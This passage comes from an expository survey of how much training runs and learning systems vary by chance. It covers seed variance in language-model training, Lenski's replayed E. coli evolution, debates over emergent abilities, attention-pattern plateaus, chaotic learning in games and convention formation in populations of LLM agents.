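In 2018, Henderson and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different methods. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that such a gap is possible but not how common it is. The result was still an effective warning at a time when researchers often compared methods on a handful of runs.

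A language model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training examples, so its early habits might reinforce themselves in the same way. But it has already learned from a vast amount of text, which makes it more like an urn that starts with many balls. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues report fairly small differences between three runs of one recipe on a model with 8 billion weights. They estimated an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points in the success rate that training would eventually approach. Three runs are too few to reveal an occasional failure, and a less stable recipe might vary more.

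Variation between training runs is also easy to confuse with variation in testing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested finished models repeatedly. On small mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate answers produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in the scores. One of these tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than 3 points. A difference between two trained models on such a test may therefore come entirely from the testing.

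Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, avoided this problem by always using the model's most probable next token. They trained language models that use about 4 billion weights per token to reason in Greek. Three runs of the same recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on the same 1,000 questions. The model from the lowest-scoring run did much worse on logic and left out the requested final line in 41 per cent of its answers, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two runs. These runs used supervised learning, in which the model imitates given examples, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning varies.

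The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos were trying to interpret. The largest of those effects was 6.3 points, and they calculate that detecting it would take about 11 seeds per recipe. This is a rough figure because they estimated the spread from only three runs. But the reasoning was in Greek with every seed, so an earlier stage of training can reliably fix one property while leaving another to chance.

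They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, regardless of language. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent, but the model still reasoned in the language of the question about 98 per cent of the time. The habit was probably already so strong that the model produced hardly any reasoning in another language for the reward to reinforce. This habit came from deliberate training, but one acquired by chance could persist in the same way.

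### Replaying evolution

A direct test for path dependence is to restart a system from earlier points in its history. Biologists have done this with bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same strain, identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. Every day his laboratory transfers 1 per cent of each population to fresh liquid, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth, and it regularly freezes samples.

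The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. All twelve populations evolved to grow faster on glucose. By generation 31,500, one had also evolved the ability to use citrate, and its numbers then rose sharply.

Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for the innovation in their 2008 paper *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*. The population might have had one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, in which case replays should succeed equally often from any starting point. Or earlier mutations might have made the final step more likely, in which case replays should succeed more often from later starting points.

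Blount and colleagues thawed bacteria from different points in the population's history and grew them again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often, though still rarely. The researchers concluded that by generation 20,000 the population had acquired at least one mutation that made this more likely. The frozen samples therefore improved the forecast, as counting the balls does for the urn, but they could not show when a particular replay would succeed.

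The odds also depended on how the bacteria were grown. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich selected directly for citrate use and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They argued that the trait had been rare only because of the way Lenski's laboratory grew the bacteria. Their result shows that *E. coli* can evolve the trait without a long history under some conditions. The replays still show that history changed the odds, because they compared ancestors and descendants under the same conditions. Predicting how often the trait will evolve therefore requires knowing both the population's history and how the bacteria will be grown.

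## Why some runs acquire an ability and others do not

Training runs that share a recipe can differ in whether they acquire an ability at all, as Lenski's populations of bacteria did. This matters for a long debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger, because much of the evidence comes from a single run at each size.

### Real jumps or strict scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. GPT-3, an early large language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic at its smaller sizes but far better at 13 billion weights. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training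 objective was the cause. But PaLM, a later model, beat chance at 540 billion weights without the major changes they had suggested. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted either improvement.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that all L tokens are right is then p^L. For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

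| Chance of getting one token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

The number of correct tokens rises steadily, but a score that requires all five to be correct stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A short test exaggerates this effect. In the first row, about one answer in 400 is right, so a 100-question test would produce no correct answers about 78 per cent of the time.

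When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family more arithmetic questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. When they counted wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by scoring them strictly.

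Strict scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion weights. One of their tests was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. The models scored about 25 per cent, no better than guessing, until their loss on the training text fell to about 2.2. Their scores then rose, and so did the probability they gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure. The Brier score, another continuous measure, began to improve earlier, though Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean progress on the task.

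*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an example of a hard threshold, a retrieval task that no transformer with fewer than a certain number of layers can solve. Researchers also dispute the statistics used to identify sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models would not count as a jump by Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), another survey, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

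### How chance can look like a jump

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, accept part of each view. They propose that near a jump, performance is bimodal across seeds, so some runs acquire the ability and others of the same size don't. In their account, the chance of success changes gradually as models get larger.

Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed ones 5 per cent, and the chance of success is 0.2 at one size and 0.8 at a larger one. The average scores are then

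smaller size: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22 per cent

larger size: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 = 73 per cent.

A researcher who trains only one model of each size will see neither average. The possible results are:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The most likely plot therefore shows a leap from 5 to 90 per cent. If the researcher adds three sizes in between, with chances of success of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, a single clean leap appears about 42 per cent of the time, and it can come between any two neighbouring sizes. Most of the other plots go up and down.

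Using the same seed at every size doesn't remove this effect. Networks of different sizes need different numbers of starting weights, so the seed gives them unrelated starts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, with the same data and settings, some seeds produced a sudden jump and others an almost straight line.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. The most common score jumped sharply as the networks got larger, but the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose more gradually.

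The smallest networks never succeeded. Highly successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or when each layer was two attention heads wide, and at those sizes the scores already split into two clusters. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. There is therefore a real threshold, as advocates of emergence claim, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. A plot with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

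A larger network can also be less likely to acquire an ability. Zhao and colleagues trained four-layer networks to count sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds for each network size. As they widened the networks, the average score first fell and then rose. Successful runs scored higher with each increase in width, so the average initially fell because fewer runs succeeded.

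The two clusters could still be an artefact of strict scoring. For a 40-digit answer, a chance of 0.9 per digit gives a score of about 1 per cent, and a chance of 0.999 gives 96 per cent, so runs that differ modestly could get very different scores. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the addition runs still formed two clusters. This measure is continuous but still strict, since a single bad token makes the loss high. Their experiments with language models are a better check because they used the ordinary loss.

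Because training many language models from scratch would have cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two already trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained all the weights further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. According to the main text, they did this 80 times for each mixture, but an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model.

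When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the training mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, their scores split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 per cent or more. When the questions made up more than 20 per cent of the mixture, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. The larger model consistently reached that score with only 10 per cent of the mixture made up of MMLU questions. In the smaller model's runs at 10 per cent, the loss on the test questions also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Training loss had only one peak, so the clusters did not simply reflect how well each run had learned the training data.

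Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the models near zero were failing to answer in the required format. The experiment mainly shows that chance affected whether a model relearned the format, and is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. All the runs inherited most of their weights from the same original training, so they can't show how much complete training runs would differ. Repairing a deliberately damaged model may also depend on chance in ways that ordinary training does not.

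Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds per setting. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right question starts with "Does", the main verb's auxiliary. A network that moves the first auxiliary would start with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules, and other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other.

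Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The larger networks followed a rule more reliably, but which rule still depended on the seed.

The chance of success may sometimes change abruptly. In the same task, the average score rose from near zero to about 80 per cent when sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10 per cent of the relevant data. It is also unclear how common such clusters are. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that when a model was trained further, about 40 per cent of runs clustered near a success rate of 0.09 and 60 per cent near 0.80. But the study used only ten seeds, and its test for two peaks gave p = 0.07, which is weak evidence. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes a similar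 split in a model with 1.5 billion weights, based on three to six seeds per condition.

### Abilities that appear at random times

Final scores don't show when a successful run acquired its ability. Pythia, a family of openly published language models, lets researchers find out because its developers saved the weights throughout training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, bringing the total to ten per size. The runs differ in both their starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

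Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested these models on a prompt that contains a string followed by the same string without its last token. They counted the task as solved if, at the end of training (143,000 steps), the model gave the missing token the highest probability. They then searched the saved weights to find when the model first did so.

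At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs at each size solved the task. At smaller sizes, only some runs did. Successful runs acquired the ability at widely varying times, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. The change within a run was abrupt even on a continuous measure. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved state and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart.

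Random timing can produce the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. Suppose small models acquire an ability somewhere between steps 50,000 and 200,000, with every step equally likely, and larger models acquire it between steps 20,000 and 120,000. If training stops at step 143,000, 62 per cent of the small models have the ability, and all of the larger ones do. The failed runs in this example would acquire the ability with more training. In the question task, however, the failed runs had learned a competing rule, so more training might not have helped them.

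Van der Wal and colleagues found more regular timing. Models of different sizes and with different seeds began to answer better than chance around step 1,000. They concluded that core language functions emerge at a consistent stage. The two findings are compatible because van der Wal and colleagues averaged scores over whole tests, while Baherwani and colleagues timed individual prompts. Even within the copying task, a model learned to solve different prompts at different times, and averaging hides these differences.

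### Attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues trace the abrupt changes back to attention. An attention layer contains several heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then combines their information in proportion to the weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern, which is roughly uniform at the start of training. A sparse pattern puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

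Copying a string takes at least two such patterns. Suppose the prompt is "7 2 5 7 2". One head attends from each token to the token before it, so the position of the 5 records that it follows a 2. At the end of the prompt, another head attends to the position that follows a 2 and copies the 5 from it. Neither head helps much with this task without the other.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether attention was preventing models from acquiring an ability by comparing the last saved version of a model before it acquired the ability with the first one after. They ran the prompt through the later version and recorded its attention patterns. They then ran it through the earlier version, substituting the recorded pattern for one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Substituting the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the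 improvement. The rest of the earlier network could therefore already do most of what the task required.

This test, called patching, shows what the model lacked just before the jump, but not why the model took so long to learn it or why one seed learned it before another. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt used in the test, which makes a strong result more likely. But on the copying task, the most effective heads for different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, so the method did not simply pick a new set of heads for each prompt.

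### Why the right pattern can take so long to find

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain the delay with a simple model that must find the one relevant token among T tokens. Because attention starts out uniform, the relevant token has a weight of only 1/T. Let w measure how well the network has learned to use that token, and a how strongly its attention favours it. Near the start, their equations are

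dw/dt = (1 + a)/τ and da/dt = w/τ, with τ = T√d,

where d is the number of values that represent each token. Both w and a start at zero. At first only w grows, because attending to a token brings no benefit until the network can use what it finds there. As w grows, attention begins to improve, which makes w grow faster. This is the same kind of self-reinforcement that lets one hidden unit pull ahead of another.

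The solution is w = sinh(t/τ), which grows slowly at first and then exponentially. Since w depends on time only through t/τ, doubling the number of tokens, T, doubles τ and therefore the time w takes to reach a given value. In simulations, the length of the plateau was proportional to T^0.99 × d^0.49, almost exactly the same scaling as τ. Repeating the relevant token within the text shortened the plateau in proportion to the number of repetitions. In an ordinary transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, the plateau also lengthened with T, but only in proportion to T^0.80.

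These equations explain why a sparse pattern appears late, but they contain no randomness. Real heads start with slightly different patterns, and self-reinforcement could turn a small initial advantage into a much earlier jump. This plausibly explains the random timing, but the simple model does not test it.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports that attention was already improving before the jump, while the loss stayed flat. The experiments mainly used shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks. Intervening directly on attention changed how long the plateau lasted.

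Baherwani and colleagues confirmed the importance of attention in tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, a one-layer transformer with eight heads received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned the output bits abruptly, and runs with different seeds learned them in different orders and at different times. When the researchers steered attention toward the correct bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

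In this task, networks had the most trouble when each output depended on about half of the input bits, rather than on only a few. With 32 input bits, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. One possible reason is the number of candidate combinations, since there are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that heads search for patterns independently, which would explain why networks with more heads learned better.

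Longer inputs can also prevent learning, even when the rule to be learned stays the same. In another task, the next state of each cell in a row depended only on the cell and its two neighbours. Four-layer transformers made no progress in 10,000 steps when the row had 512 cells. With attention steered toward the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. These tasks are much simpler than using language, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether attention also limits more sophisticated abilities in models with more than a billion weights.

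### Forecasting an ability from one run

A single run gives very little information about the chance of success. At 90 per cent confidence, the chance could still be as high as 90 per cent after one failure, or as low as 10 per cent after one success. Even after ten successes in ten runs, as with the larger Pythia models, the chance of failure could be as high as 21 per cent at the same confidence level.

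Repeating small runs can reveal an ability that a single run would probably miss, for example because only one small model in ten acquires it. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting a larger model's results by predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

Fewer runs may be enough if researchers can detect an ability before it shows up in ordinary tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One has a small model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, which can reveal very low success rates. The other trains small models further on the task, so the ability appears at a smaller size. Both can improve forecasts of the general trend, but a small model's result still comes from one run, and another run might give a different result.

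Changes inside a network during training may also help predict when it will acquire an ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) covers six model sizes with three seeds each. Seeds typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps in when they acquired a hard task, but they consistently acquired easy tasks first. A change in the network's internal representations preceded the ability in all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed. Such a signal can still give false alarms if it also appears in runs that never acquire the ability.

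The preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when the heads that copy repeated sequences will form in individual seeds, and reports error ranges and a measured rate of false alarms. It includes runs in which the data or the network's design prevented this ability from developing. If other researchers confirm the result, it would show that the timing of at least one ability is predictable within a run. But the forecast relies on a signal that develops during training, so engineers can't use it to predict before a run starts whether a particular seed will succeed.

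## When learners adapt to one another

In most of the experiments so far, a network learned from data that did not change in response to it. When two learners play against each other, each one's progress changes what the other has to learn. Their strategies may then keep changing chaotically, or settle by chance on one of several stable arrangements. In some groups, a shared bias makes one arrangement far more likely than the others, so the outcome is easy to predict.

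### Learning rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement. Each player's strategy is how often they play rock, paper and scissors, written x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the first player and y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the second. The winner of a round gets 1 point and the loser −1. In a tie, the first player gets ε and the second −ε, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Sato and colleagues give the example of two broadcasters competing in the same time slot for an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the audience may still slightly prefer one broadcaster's version.

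The first player's average payoffs are

rock: εy₁ − y₂ + y₃

paper: y₁ + εy₂ − y₃

scissors: −y₁ + y₂ + εy₃

and each frequency changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff of the current strategy).

Each of the two players uses a move more often when it earns more than their average payoff, and less often when it earns less.

If both players choose each move a third of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. These learners never reach it if they start from any other mixture of the three moves. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the growth rates of the six frequencies add up to zero, so the product of the frequencies, x₁x₂x₃y₁y₂y₃, stays constant. This product is 1/729 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else.

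If ties are worth nothing, the strategies circle the equilibrium in a regular way. With other tie payoffs, some starting strategies lead to chaos. Sato and colleagues started both players at 50 per cent rock, split the rest of the second player's strategy equally between paper and scissors, and varied the first player's share of paper. The table shows the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate.

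| First player's starting share of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The true exponents for ε = 0 are all zero, so the first column shows a numerical error of about 0.001. At ε = 0.25, moving one percentage point from scissors to paper turns chaotic learning into regular learning. Chaotic and regular trajectories are so finely interwoven that nobody can tell in advance which kind will follow from an arbitrary start.

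During this chaos, the players' average payoffs equal those at the equilibrium, although individual payoffs fluctuate more. If the two tie payoffs don't add up to zero, the players instead move from rock to paper to scissors and stay near each for longer and longer. When the sum is positive, the lengths of these stays vary irregularly.

### Why neither player can forecast the other

In principle, anyone who knew both players' strategies exactly could calculate the rest of the game, but the players see only moves and rewards. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* points out that such learners don't know they are playing a game, because other players affect them only through the rewards they receive.

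Suppose a player watches 10,000 of the opponent's moves while the opponent's strategy hardly changes, and estimates that one move has a frequency near one half. The typical error is 0.005. With an exponent of 0.049, errors grow tenfold in about 47 units of time, so after about 94 units the error is as large as the frequency. One unit is the time a move takes to become about 2.7 times as frequent if it earns one point more than average. Watching a million moves instead would extend the forecast by only 47 units.

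Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. A player who uses the forecast to choose better moves no longer follows the old rule, so the opponent learns from different results.

Sato and colleagues argue that chaos can help explain why intelligent players fail to reach the equilibrium. If an opponent's strategy followed a regular cycle, a player could exploit it with even a crude forecast, so the cycle would be unlikely to last between clever players. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, where neither player can improve by forecasting.

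The long-run pattern can still be predictable. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) reconstructs the learning rule for a game with ε = 0.25 from limited data. Although the game is chaotic, the trajectories of the reconstructed system cross a chosen surface in almost the same pattern as those of the original.

### Games with many moves

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, therefore drew games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Their players keep a score for each move and update it by the rule

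new score = (1 − α) × old score + average payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

Each player then chooses a move with a frequency proportional to e^(β × score). α measures how fast players forget. At α = 0 they give equal weight to every past payoff, and at α = 0.01 a payoff counts half as much after 69 steps. β measures how strongly scores affect choices. As in Sato and colleagues' model, the rule is deterministic because players average over many rounds before adjusting their strategies.

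A third number, Γ, is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At −1, one player's gain is the other's loss; at 0, the payoffs are unrelated; and at +1, both players always receive the same amount.

Galla and Farmer varied Γ from −1, where the players' payoffs are opposite, to 0, where they are unrelated. Strategies usually converged to fixed values when memories were short and payoffs were nearly opposite, and usually ended in repeating cycles or chaos when memories were long and payoffs were unrelated. The most complex chaos occurred with very long memories and a Γ of about −0.6, and they could not explain why.

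For small β and very many moves, the boundary between stable and unstable learning depends only on Γ and the ratio α/β. This ratio matters because a move that always earns a payoff π builds up a score of at most π/α, so its effect on choices is at most βπ/α. If players forget quickly, no move can gain a large advantage, so the players keep mixing their moves.

The published version of *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013) distinguishes three regimes. In one, the players' strategies converge to a unique outcome. In another, they may converge, but to any of a huge number of outcomes. In the third, they never settle.

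Shared interests can create many possible outcomes. If two players always get the same payoff, neither can gain by switching moves alone when their combination of moves has the highest payoff in both its row and its column of the payoff table. With 50 moves each and payoffs drawn at random, each of the 2,500 combinations has a 1 in 99 chance of being stable in this way, so there are about 25 stable combinations on average. If the two players' payoffs are unrelated, the chance is 1 in 2,500, and the average is one. Players with long memories and shared interests can therefore settle firmly and still be hard to forecast, because which stable combination they reach depends on where they start.

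Galla and Farmer saw some strategies change in complicated ways for a long time and then suddenly converge, so a pair of learners that hasn't settled yet may still do so. But away from the boundary between stable and unstable learning, games with the same parameters behaved fairly consistently. An analyst can therefore often predict what kind of behaviour to expect, even without being able to predict the strategies.

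Galla and Farmer think real people may learn in or near the chaotic regime. Pooled data from experiments with human players suggest an α/β of about 0.03, which could be low enough for chaos if the payoffs are not close to opposite. But those experiments used games with only a few moves, and the ratio varied considerably between games.

### How often learning fails to settle

*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos can appear even when each player has only two moves, one fewer than in rock-paper-scissors. With more players, chaos may become the normal case. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018), Sanders, Farmer and Galla calculated that, in games with very many moves, the range of parameters that lead to a stable outcome shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

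These results might depend on the learning rule. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested six well-known rules and found that best-reply cycles were a common cause of failure to settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best reply to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock again. The more of a game such cycles take up, the less likely the players are to settle, and cycles dominate in games that are both complicated and competitive.

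Random games are a useful baseline, but people often choose or design the games they play, and many real interactions reward agreement. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos even among learners with strongly aligned interests. They adjust their strategies in fixed-size steps and keep failing to coordinate. Unlike Sato and colleagues' players, they do worse on average than they would at the equilibrium.

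### Language models that agree on a name

In the naming game, players benefit only from agreement, so the population can settle on any of the available names. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of one language model play the game in populations of 24. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, including both players' choices, and never mentioned a larger population. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents adapted only through the interactions listed in their prompts.

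Every model that Ashery and colleagues tested reached agreement, three of the four within 15 rounds. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters. Nobody had instructed the agents to agree on a convention.

Ashery and colleagues ran 40 populations of each model, with agents choosing between only two names, Q and M, to see which name each population settled on. They also recorded which name agents chose when their memories were empty.

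| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from a 50–50 split. All 80 populations of the two Llama-3 models still settled on M, although Llama-3 agents had at first chosen it slightly less often than the alternative. For these models, a population's final choice would be much easier to predict than an agent's first choice.

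Ashery and colleagues describe this collective bias as common to all the models they tested, but the evidence for Claude is weaker. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. With the names F and J, Llama-3 populations chose F in 24 of 40 runs, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time. These populations may have settled on a name almost entirely by chance.

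### How a group can be more predictable than its members

The bias in the Llama-3.1 populations came from how agents reacted to their memories. After a successful interaction, an agent almost always repeated the name it had used, and after a failure it almost always switched. This favoured neither name in the first two interactions, but by the third, agents were choosing M about 56 per cent of the time.

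Some agents had played Q against M and then M against Q, while others had played M against Q and then Q against M. If the model had treated the names alike, it would have chosen M after the first history as often as it chose Q after the second. Instead, it chose M 55 per cent of the time after the first and Q only 15 per cent after the second. The bias was therefore present in the individual model, but tests with an empty memory could not reveal it.

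Even a small bias of this kind can decide what a population does. Suppose agents start evenly split between two names and switch one at a time until all agree, and each switch is towards M with probability p. The chance that N agents settle on M is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(N/2)).

| Chance that a switch is towards M | 24 agents settle on M | 240 agents settle on M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
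| 0.51 | 62% | 99% |
| 0.55 | 92% | almost 100% |

In this simplified model, a single switch is hard to predict in every row. Without a bias, the final name is just as hard to predict, however large the group. With a bias, the group needs many more switches towards M than towards Q before it agrees, and the larger the group, the less likely chance is to outweigh the bias. This matches earlier work, cited in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), which found that population size strongly affects how predictable and how biased agreement becomes.

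Predicting a group may require knowing how its members respond to one another, as well as how often each member chooses each action. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same individual frequencies but opposite collective effects. Suppose two people each choose A half the time and B half the time. If the second always copies the first, they always agree, and if the second always does the opposite, they never agree.

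One objection to the naming experiments is that the models may just have reproduced patterns from their training data. Ashery and colleagues tested this by replacing the letters with random six-character strings that the model initially chose about equally often. The populations still showed a collective bias. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) also notes that initially unbiased agents settled on some conventions more often than others. Familiarity with the game might help a model reach agreement, but it would not explain why agents settle on one random string over another.

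### What a committed minority can change

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one name and introduced committed agents, which always used the other. With Llama-3, one committed agent in a population of 48 was enough to overturn Q, but overturning M took six. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while overturning M took 10 out of 24. With Claude, five out of 24 could overturn either name, which fits its weaker preference. With Llama-2, overturning Q took 11 out of 24, and overturning M took 16, a majority.

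Groups thus settle on the favoured name from more starting points, and it is harder to displace once established. These thresholds are rough because each condition had only ten runs, or three for Llama-3. In most tests, the minority also had only 30 rounds to succeed, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Agents in these experiments could meet anyone in the population. In real groups, they may meet only their neighbours, which may delay or prevent agreement. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) allows up to 100,000 rounds and classifies populations that have not agreed by then as non-converged. Such a population might still agree later, so failing to converge in time is not evidence of chaos.

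### Running the same society many times

With only one run, researchers can't tell whether a group reached its outcome by chance or through a shared bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses two measures that help separate these cases. The experiment had 13 populations of language models choose among 48 songs, with eight separate worlds for each strength of social influence. One measure is how far the songs' market shares differ from their shares under independent choice. The other, called unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds.

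If social influence makes the same song a hit in every world, the first measure is high and unpredictability is low, which suggests a collective bias. If a different song becomes a hit in each world, both measures are high. In the experiment, differences from independent choice persisted as choices accumulated, but they developed differently across models and worlds.

Early accidents can also have lasting effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes 50 runs of a simulated market whose participants used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company Orion Labs finished as market leader in 37 of them, but its final market share ranged from 7 to 81 per cent. Its lowest share came in a run where a critical incident hit it in round 7, before it had gained a large share. In eight runs where the first critical incident came in round 20 or later, it finished with 32 to 73 per cent.

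The 37 wins are a poor guide to how often Orion Labs would lead. The runs used ten seeds under five sets of conditions, and runs with the same seed had the same early incidents, so there were only ten incident histories.

Other simulated societies are more repeatable. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions. The agents had individual personas and lasting memories, and chose whether and with whom to communicate. Most measures of the agents and their social network were stable across runs. Many of the same pairs also formed across runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain.

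*Emergence World* (2026) reports similar consistency in smaller worlds of ten agents, run for 15 simulated days. It repeated each of its five configurations several times, and the broad behaviour stayed the same although the numbers varied. In both studies, every repetition began with the same personas or roles, which may explain much of the stability. In the 50-agent world, giving an agent another agent's persona moved its behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the other's, and giving it the other's memory moved it slightly further.

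## What stays the same across runs and what differs

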